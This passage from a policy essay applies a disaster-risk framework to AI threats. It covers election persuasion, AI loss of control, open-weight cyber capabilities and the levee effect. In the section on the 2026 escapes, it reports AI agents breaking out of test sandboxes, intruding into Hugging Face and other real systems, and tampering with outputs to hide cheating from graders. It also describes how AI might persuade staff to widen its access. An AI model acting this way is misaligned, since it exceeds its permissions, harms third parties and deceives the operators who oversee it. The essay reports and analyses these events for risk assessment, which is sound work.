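Lowering people's exposure to political material can cut them off from arguments, unlike moving a village off a flood plain, because someone has to decide which material counts as misleading. Governments have an interest in what voters hear about them, and calling a population "vulnerable" to persuasion can make censorship sound like public health. The word also implies that voters who change their minds have been harmed. Argyle (2025) argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democracy depends on persuasion, and on people being able to consider reliable information about many positions.

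At least 29 US states now ban or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. A rule broad enough to cover every harmful fake would probably cover satire too. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued over a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law on free-speech grounds.

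One response is to let users filter content themselves. The social network Bluesky, for example, lets people choose moderation services run by other groups and switch them off later. This keeps the decision away from the government, but it helps only people who want it, and someone who enjoys a false story is unlikely to filter it out.

Transparency measures are even less restrictive. Archives of political ads let journalists see who paid for each one. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and look for new political slants, since hidden persuasion has to appear in the answers. Publicizing a slant may also weaken its effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people are less persuaded by a model they consider biased.

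Remedies after the vote avoid censorship, but they repair only some kinds of harm. A recount of paper ballots can disprove a fake video of officials destroying votes. It cannot help if a lie changed how people voted, because the ballots then record what those voters chose. A public investigation can expose the lie, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case a country can rerun the election.

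Romania reran its presidential election after its Constitutional Court annulled the first round in December 2024, citing evidence of a coordinated online campaign. Officials then barred the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu, from the new election. Many Romanians saw the remedy as an attack on democracy. Being able to rerun an election is therefore a poor reason to call a threat tolerable, even if a rerun is sometimes necessary.

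### Residual risk and verdict

The test requires a measure of loss, and no good one exists. A changed opinion is not a loss if the argument was honest. Polls are not a good measure either. The headline figure in Rafferty (2026), *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, leaves out anyone who was fooled and never found out. Brookings concluded that there was too little data to say whether AI had mattered in 2024.

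Even a careful experiment can miss an effect large enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues estimated that hidden persuasion would move support for a basic-income proposal by 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7. In a race decided by one point, there would be a tie if half a percent of voters switched from the winner to the loser. Reliably detecting a shift that small would take roughly 150,000 participants, nearly 60 times as many as completed the study.

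Everyday AI persuasion is provisionally acceptable. By the best field estimate, hidden persuasion has about the same effect as campaign advertising, which democracies already tolerate, and warnings might halve the effect of the more dangerous open conversations. But the effect of hidden persuasion is small mainly because passing remarks persuade weakly, and partly because many users never encounter one. No defence is responsible for either. If voters come to rely on one or two assistants for political information, exposure could rise quickly without any change in the technology.

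The evidence doesn't justify either a pass or a fail for close elections and last-minute fakes. Fast corrections and paper ballots are worth having either way, because they limit the damage without requiring anyone to judge political arguments. Narrow measures against the hazard itself, such as prosecuting people who lie about when or how to vote, can reduce some of the remaining risk. Broader limits on political speech would need much stronger evidence of harm than anyone has produced. Platforms and AI companies could help provide that evidence by letting researchers measure how much persuasive material reaches voters and what voters do after seeing it.

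## AI systems that escape their operators' control

The threats described so far all begin with a person who wants to steal, deceive or kill. An AI system can also do harm that nobody intended if it pursues a task in a way its operators did not want or carries on after they try to stop it. People have lost control of such a system when they can no longer correct or stop it.

The hazard is a capable AI system starting to act against its operators' intentions. Exposure is everything the system can reach through its functions and permissions, such as an email account, a company's files or the controls of a power station. Vulnerability depends on how much people rely on the system and how hard it would be for them to notice a mistake, switch the system off and repair the damage. A hospital is exposed if it lets an AI agent order drugs, and it is more vulnerable if it has dismissed the staff who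 used to order them. A shop that uses an agent to draft product descriptions faces little risk.

### A hazard that starts inside

An AI agent may already have a login because its operators gave it one, whereas a hacker has to get into the network, much as a storm surge has to get past the embankment. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that many security experts now advise companies to treat AI agents much like employees who might go rogue. This precaution doesn't require assuming that the agents are malicious, just as a bank limits what any one clerk can do without assuming that its clerks are thieves.

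Capable systems may also be able to change exposure and vulnerability themselves. A cyclone cannot persuade people to move to lower ground, but an AI system might persuade an employee to give it more access, exploit a flaw to reach systems it was not meant to use, or delete the backups.

Suppose a company has 1,000 computer systems and lets an agent use 10 of them. If the agent misbehaves, it damages every system it can reach, at a cost of $50,000 each. The value of limiting its permissions depends on the chance that it can break out of them and reach all 1,000:

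| Chance of breaking out | Expected loss with access to 10 systems | Expected loss with access to 5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 1% | $995,000 | $747,500 | 25% |
| 10% | $5.45 million | $5.23 million | 4% |

Halving the agent's permissions halves the loss only if the agent cannot bypass them. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking out, nearly all the expected loss comes from systems the company never let it use.

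### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) partly because official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores an instruction and is then switched off could meet the first definition but not the second.

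They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database after its users told it to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
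| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which is permanent | Human extinction |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, although they think some may be early warnings.

Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure taken from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation. The scale ends at $550 trillion, so bounded loss of control can mean anything from an expensive accident to a global catastrophe nearly 400,000 times as costly. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover would have counted as bounded loss of control if an AI system had caused it by accident. A society might tolerate an occasional loss of that size, but not one near the top of the range.

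The degrees are supposed to reflect both severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph effectively has only one dimension. It can't represent a system that does little damage at first but that nobody can remove.

### Permissions as exposure

Researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore leave those questions open and focus on what people can decide now.

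They begin with the deployment context, meaning what the system does and where. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose the army's targets. They think a failure could be especially serious in critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

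"Affordances" are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access, email or the ability to run code. Permissions determine what the system may do with those means. For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts, not publish them.

For each function, operators should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. They should grant only the permissions the task needs, a practice security specialists call least privilege. They should also expect that future systems may try to persuade people to grant more permissions.

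In the disaster formula, an AI system's functions and permissions determine exposure. The deployment context also affects vulnerability, because the same mistake does more harm in a control room than in an archive. Reducing exposure by withholding a permission is usually much easier than moving a village off a flood plain, if the operator does it before anyone depends on the system.

Restricting a system makes it less useful. An agent that cannot send email cannot answer customers, and one that must ask before every action saves little time. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to come under growing pressure to loosen the limits as AI improves.

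### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had escaped and, without being told to, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

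The later technical report from OpenAI shows how long the warning signs had been there:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over some of its internal software, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
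| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion, without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the intrusion |

OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within a day or so of the tests resuming. OpenAI took eleven more days to notice the activity that led it to discover what had happened. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

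The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models got out through internet access left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, not by forcing their way out. Their instructions said that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

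The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on. Another suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing they were simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The cases still count as the hazard here, because the models did something their operators had not intended.

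On the same day in early August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed further escapes. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked identities to plant malware and another broke into a real website.

### What the escapes show about exposure

Both companies were wrong about what their models could reach. Anthropic thought its models had no internet connection when they did, and OpenAI relied on software with flaws that nobody had discovered. A list of permissions records what operators mean to allow, which may be much less than what the system can do. Operators can avoid mistakes like Anthropic's by checking every connection before a test. Unknown flaws are harder to guard against, so OpenAI concludes that least privilege is still vital but that no single control is enough.

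The tests also exposed organisations that were not running them. Hugging Face could not have reduced its exposure by choosing its own AI tools more carefully. Ordinary security work protected it, and its staff contained the intrusion before they knew where it came from. By contrast, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The Claude models had relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so ordinary security measures would probably have helped.

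Exposure can also grow while a task is running. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineer Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for judging the danger only once, at the start. He argues that every time an agent gains a new ability, its operators should reconsider which tools it may use and whether it should continue at all.

The damage was small, and the operators could still shut the models down. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents never copied themselves elsewhere. The models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, and by 25 July the company had shut down the one mainly responsible. The incidents look like deviations on the scale in the *Playbook*.

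These tests are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents misbehave, because the models were told to hack and lacked their usual safeguards. When OpenAI repeated its test with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That greatly reduces the hazard, but the number of incidents would not be negligible if enough agents were running. Anthropic's six runs with break-ins were about one in 23,500. At a rate a hundred times lower, a billion runs would still produce more than 400 break-ins.

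80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that later incidents may do far more damage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also calls the episode a warning shot and recommends rules for AI systems that developers use internally. The episode is a strong warning about containment in particular, because OpenAI and Anthropic have more experience with their own models than almost any customer will have.

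### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues expect that limits on permissions will eventually stop being enough. They predict that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. People might create this state by granting too much access to keep up with competitors, or an AI system might create it by getting around the limits on its access.

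The term is broader than "vulnerability" in the disaster formula. It combines a dangerous ability, which belongs to the hazard, with wide access, which is exposure. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error unrelated to the system's goals.

One example of a pure malfunction is an older language model that was asked about an unusual string of characters and explained the word "distribute" instead. The example shows how unpredictable such errors can be, but it is weak support for the idea that a malfunction alone could cause a lasting loss of control, because being broken does not in itself make a system resist repair.

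Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state should expect to lose control eventually, since nobody can prove that a trigger will never occur. But the risk over any period depends on the yearly chance of a loss of control and how that chance changes. If it is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one loss of control in a century is 63 percent. If it is 0.01 percent every year, the chance over a century is about 1 percent. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2 percent. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so their argument establishes that the danger would last, but not that disaster would be likely within any particular period.

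They advise a society that does reach this state to keep the trigger from ever leading to a disaster, which would require thorough testing before each deployment, limits on what a system can affect, and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly. The plans need work, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* illustrates. It describes 2025 exercises in which participants faced an urgent loss of control at an AI company, and which showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

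### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control even if no AI system escapes. They might hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be impossible to say when it happened. But they leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain.

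Suppose that every year an organisation hands AI systems a tenth of the decisions its people still make. No single year would stand out as the moment to object, but people would make 90 percent of decisions after one year, 35 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty.

Putting a person formally in charge of an AI system may do little to control it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that requiring human approval for every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation. The person tends to approve decisions without really checking them, or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor.

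Gradually handing control to AI mostly raises vulnerability. The AI may do exactly what its operators want for years while staff forget how to do the work, and the harm appears only when something goes wrong. A power company that handed its grid to AI a decade ago might have nobody left who could restore the electricity by hand, as Ukrainian workers did in 2015.

Organisations can resist this by practising without the AI, keeping staff who understand the work and making automated actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend fail-safes, which return a machine to a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Nobody has measured how well organisations keep up such practices when a competitor saves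 money by dropping them.

A sudden loss of control would be obvious but might leave people only hours to respond, while a gradual loss would give them years but little reason to act on any given day. A gradual loss can also make a sudden one harder to handle, because a society that has forgotten how to run its power stations has fewer ways to stop an AI system that suddenly misbehaves.

### Can resilience work against superintelligence?

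Narayanan and Kapoor believe limits on deployment and resilient institutions can contain the harm from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that these measures would fail against a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They want an international halt to work that could produce one.

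The two pairs agree on more than their conclusions suggest:

| Premise | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep becoming more capable | Yes | Yes, unless governments stop it |
| Developers can rely on training to make a very capable AI safe | No, the main defences must lie elsewhere | No, it would end up with goals nobody chose |
| An AI with the wrong goals would reveal itself while the stakes were low | Probably, since it must first prove reliable in less important work | Not dependably, since it could behave well until it was able to win |
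| People can keep a highly capable AI from gaining great power | Yes | No, it would find a way to take it |
| People with AI tools can match any AI acting alone | Yes, in nearly everything that matters | No |

The dispute depends on the last premise. If people using AI can match any AI system, they can usually detect its deceptions, enforce its permissions and recover from its mistakes. Otherwise, each of these defences works only if the system fails to find a way around it.

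Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People have gained this power mainly through technology, which now includes AI. The two accept that machines far outplay people at chess, but think few real tasks are like chess. In politics or war, so much depends on chance that even a perfect planner would do little better than a skilled team.

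Yudkowsky and Soares compare facing a superintelligence to playing a leading chess program. A beginner can predict that the program will win, but not which moves it will make. Likewise, they argue, people could not predict how a superintelligence would defeat them, so they could not prepare the right defence. They also stress that methods that worked on weaker systems might fail the first time a system was strong enough to defeat everyone, and humanity would then have no second attempt.

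The dispute therefore depends on how closely the real world resembles chess. Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's victories over elite debaters and professional canvassers are evidence against this prediction, but they are not decisive. People often give to charity willingly, so the canvassing donations need not have been against the donors' interests, and AI's lead over well-prepared debaters vanished when it had to match human speed and length. The debate result fits the view that speed is AI's main advantage, but an AI system trying to escape would have no reason to slow down.

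The July escape also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They hope to stop capable systems from gaining power by deciding carefully what to give them, but OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tampered with their own outputs to hide cheating from automated graders, though there was little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. However, people at Hugging Face, using their own AI tools, detected and stopped the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this for today's systems, but it is little evidence about much stronger ones.

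*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that superintelligence is a confused or impossible idea and that control can work without alignment. A weakness of the second claim is that people can use AI to supervise AI only if they can trust the supervisor. If training cannot make one system reliable, it may not make its supervisor reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler supervisors may be easier to trust, but such supervisors may also miss more.

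Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain how a system much better at thinking than people would gain power, since intelligence does not by itself provide factories, laboratories or armies, and experiments take time. If the system needed years of human help, people would have many chances to notice. Their case is strongest if AI improves suddenly or hides its progress well. Neither side can settle this by observation, because nobody has built a system this capable.

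Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that it is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But if the measurements had kept showing 2 percent, governments would have had good reason to prepare, so the comparison does not support ignoring the risk.

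The choice between the two views matters because some defences against ordinary AI could make a superintelligence more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly and making AI widely available to defenders, because they think restricting it to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They acknowledge that their policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

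Other measures make sense on either view, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who think superintelligence could arrive within a decade. Despite their differences, they agree that AI should not control critical systems on its own.

### Verdict for limited systems

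A system is limited, as the term is used here, if people can still detect what it is doing, cut off its access and repair the damage. Today's agents are limited in this sense, though the July escape shows that detection can be slow.

Limited systems provisionally pass the test. Even if agents keep misbehaving at the present rate, operators can keep most losses small by giving agents few permissions, not giving AI sole control of essential services and maintaining backups that it cannot reach. Organisations with no connection to an agent can protect themselves much as they would against hackers. Losses so far have been well within what societies accept from ordinary software failures and intrusions.

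This favorable assessment depends on operators applying those limits, which commercial pressure discourages. It also doesn't cover a single agent with access to nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe how an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The remaining risk is therefore a rare, large accident where too much depends on one system. Operators can reduce that risk by dividing the work among systems that don't share the same weaknesses.

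### Verdict for far more capable systems

Hardening fails against a system that could outmanoeuvre everyone trying to stop it. Such a system could remove the limits on exposure to it, and people might be completely unable to cope. This makes it one of the extreme hazards for which Liu and colleagues concede that exposure and vulnerability matter little. The only remaining options would be to reduce the hazard itself, either by not building the system or by first making sure that it will not act against people's intentions.

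The test assumes that such a system exists and has turned against its operators, and assesses only whether defences would be enough. The failing verdict therefore doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a system is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that no AI will gain that kind of advantage over people who have AI of their own. If they are right, the verdict applies only to a hypothetical system, but the harm from wrongly relying on resilience could be permanent.

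No one knows where the boundary between the two kinds of system is, and a system might cross it without anyone noticing. One practical sign that a system had crossed it would be that skilled defenders with the best available tools could neither keep it inside a test environment nor remove it once it got out. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep a system inside a test environment but was able to remove it after it got out.

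## What the cases share, and who has to act

In all five cases, the people who would suffer the harm control only a small part of the defence against it:

| Threat | Who can lower exposure | Who can lower vulnerability | What a person at risk can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Firms that take systems off the internet | Software makers that remove flaws, and firms that install the fixes | Update a phone or laptop |
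| Phishing and impersonation | Email providers and platforms that block messages | Employers that require security keys, and banks that check payments | Call back on a known number |
| Engineered pandemics | Building owners who clean the air, and governments that stockpile respirators | Vaccine makers, and governments that order from them | Stay at home or buy a respirator |
| Political persuasion | Platforms, broadcasters and AI companies | Election offices, schools and news editors | Choose sources carefully |
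| AI systems out of control | Companies that decide what their agents may do | Operators of essential services that keep backups and manual controls | Almost nothing |

Individuals have little control over many of these defences. A patient cannot patch a hospital's scanner, and a pupil cannot install lamps in a classroom. Firms have more control, but many of them use software they didn't write and work in buildings they don't own. Governments run few of these defences themselves, but they can make others act, as the UK did when it required banks to repay victims of transfer scams.

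### Central decisions behind scattered protection

A few decisions often determine whether the things that hardening protects are safe. Hardening looks decentralised because those things are scattered across millions of homes, offices and machines.

Default settings are a good example. Google began offering a free second login step in 2011, but by 2018 fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google switched it on automatically for more than 150 million people, and later reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, though some attackers switched to other kinds of file.

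Sometimes users can do nothing until the supplier acts. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it sends out the updated browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) exploited that gap using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. With about $1,000 of computing, the model produced a web page that could read the files of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The experiments compromised six recent releases of the browser. Even careful users were exposed, because they had no update to install. Mozilla could protect about 200 million people by shortening the delay.

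Tenants and pupils depend on building owners in the same way. ASHRAE's infection-control standard protects nobody until owners adopt it or governments write it into building codes. For vaccines, the decisive step may be a purchase. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it, which gave the manufacturers a stronger reason to prepare than any household's order could have.

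Central decisions about defence can also fail everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. But they usually restrict people less than limits on AI would, because users can often turn off a default setting.

### The argument for dropping limits on AI

A government that trusted hardening might decide to leave AI capabilities alone. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread despite central limits.
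2. The people at risk can protect themselves.
3. That protection is enough.

All three must be true of the same threat. If capabilities spread anyway, hardening is necessary but may not be enough. The argument also does not apply to hazard-side measures that do not restrict AI, such as DNA screening.

### How fast capabilities spread

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It loses those options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then copy and modify the model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long companies can restrict access to a new capability.

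AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and ones released about seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. A long attack cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers general ability, and measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

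| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months (6–10 months through most of 2025) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. Raschka's leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because nobody had released a better open model. Barry's figure also runs to the date of measurement. If it ran only to GLM-5.3's release in August, it would be about four or five months, which is within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the hacking scores come from only a few tests. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores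 earlier with private models.

Capabilities therefore spread, usually within about half a year. But companies choose to publish weights, and a government could stop some companies from doing so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. An American ban alone would have achieved little in December, because the best American open model at the time, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi.

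### What defenders can do with a head start

Limiting access to an AI model, even for a few months, gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and restricted access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Just Security, the programme began with 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations. Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits.

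*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open-weight model was released. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of other recent open models.

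How much a head start helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose fixes are available on the first day and organisations take 55 days to install half of them, the rate Verizon found for flaws that attackers were exploiting. If they install half of the remaining fixes every 55 days, 31 percent of the flaws will still be open after 93 days, and about 10 percent after six months. In practice, defenders first need time to find the flaws and write the fixes. A few months is far too short to replace old hospital equipment or clean the air in most buildings.

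Limits can also hinder defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the Substack writer joshuasaxe181906 objected that limits kept Mythos from defenders just as attackers gained strong open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because guardrails stopped leading American models from helping. Giving vetted defenders access would reduce this problem, but someone then has to decide who qualifies, and small organisations may be left out.

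In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. His evidence was that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of critical flaws was then disclosed, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He thinks open models speed up the risk without changing its nature, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

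GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos for about four months, which weakens his comparison. If little changed in September, that may be partly because they had already fixed many of the flaws. The quiet month cannot show what an open release in April would have done.

### Whether people at risk can protect themselves

The Firefox experiment shows one case in which they cannot. The wider evidence is mainly expert opinion, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, where participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

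The study defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure meant how far a group's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity meant how much the group would be harmed if the hazard occurred. The study's single score combines two factors that the disaster formula separates, so readers can't tell from a high score which factor to lower. The definition of exposure also fits AI accidents better than attacks, because someone who has never used a computer can still catch an engineered virus.

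On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated both AI users and members of the public affected by AI at 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly all the risks. But the affected members of the public scored 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. The highest responsibility scores, mostly 4 or 5, went to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

This finding counts against the idea that people can protect themselves, but only indirectly, because the responsibility score combined what a group should do, what it can do and how much it causes the harm. A low score might mean that people cannot act, or that it would be unfair to expect them to. One participant gave both reasons, writing that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk, and that making them responsible could add to the harm.

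Hardening can still work despite this mismatch. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, yet flying is safe because manufacturers and regulators do their jobs. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI still lacks most of the standards, enforcement and liability rules that give those in charge a reason to act. An AI developer pays for any extra safety work itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

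The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. For weapons and cyberattacks, their average estimate was 21 percent if organisations took no new measures and 12 percent if they took "pragmatic" ones. The study left "pragmatic" largely undefined, so experts could have imagined limits on AI as well as hardening. The nine-point difference cannot show what hardening alone would achieve.

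These figures are the participants' beliefs, which may all be wrong in the same direction. The participants were not proven forecasters, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The researchers and other participants invited 826 experts, of whom 163 took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk, all before the attacks and escapes of 2026. The finding about who is vulnerable is easier to trust than the probabilities, because it fits what the five cases show about who controls each defence.

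### The levee effect

Whether protection is enough varies by threat, but even a defence that works can lose its value if people respond by taking more risk.

Flood researchers call this the levee effect. A levee, or flood embankment, keeps out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind it. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys more than it would have before. The American geographer Gilbert White described the pattern in the 1940s.

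In the invented seaside town, an embankment cut the average loss from $900,000 to $300,000 a year. If the town then tripled the value of the buildings behind it, the average would return to $900,000 and a five-metre surge would cost $180 million instead of $60 million. The town might still be better off because it could use the new buildings, but it would no longer be safer than it was before the embankment.

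A 2020 study led by Ruknul Ferdous found signs of the effect in Bangladesh, where only parts of the Jamuna River's flood plain have strong levees. Population density rose more in the better-protected areas, and the 2017 floods killed a smaller share of people in the less protected ones. But the study compared only four areas, and governments may build levees where they already expect growth. Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that new development accounted for 79 percent of the benefits officials expected from the New Orleans levee project begun after a 1965 hurricane. Much of that development flooded in Hurricane Katrina.

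An AI counterpart would be a company that gives its agents wider access because it has better safeguards. If safeguards made an agent a tenth as likely to misbehave and the company let it reach ten times as many systems, the expected loss would stay the same, but each failure would cause ten times the loss.

There is little evidence that this happens. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been supervising it differently, and there is no evidence that a new safeguard caused the difference. OpenAI's July tests are a closer match, because the company would probably have kept its safeguards on if it had not trusted the test environment to contain its models, but they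 are only one incident. A proper study would compare how much access companies gave their agents before and after adopting a safeguard, and nobody seems to have done one.

Flood planners can limit the levee effect by restricting building behind the levee. Companies could likewise set limits on an agent's access before improving its safeguards, and require a separate decision to raise those limits.

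### Defences and the will to limit the hazard

Visible defences might also weaken political support for limiting the hazard. If companies patch their software quickly and nothing terrible happens, legislators may conclude that dangerous models need no limits. In the first article, Lambert reasoned similarly from a quiet month, although the month may have been quiet partly because of an earlier limit.

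Climate researchers have tested a version of this worry. In a 2015 study led by Amanda Carrico, Americans who read about adapting to climate change did not become less willing to support emissions cuts. A German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016 found that people who learned about a proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles bought more carbon offsets. These results are mildly reassuring about the public, but they provide little evidence about companies and politicians who already oppose limits and would welcome an argument against them.

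### Buterin, Bernardi, Bostrom and Amodei

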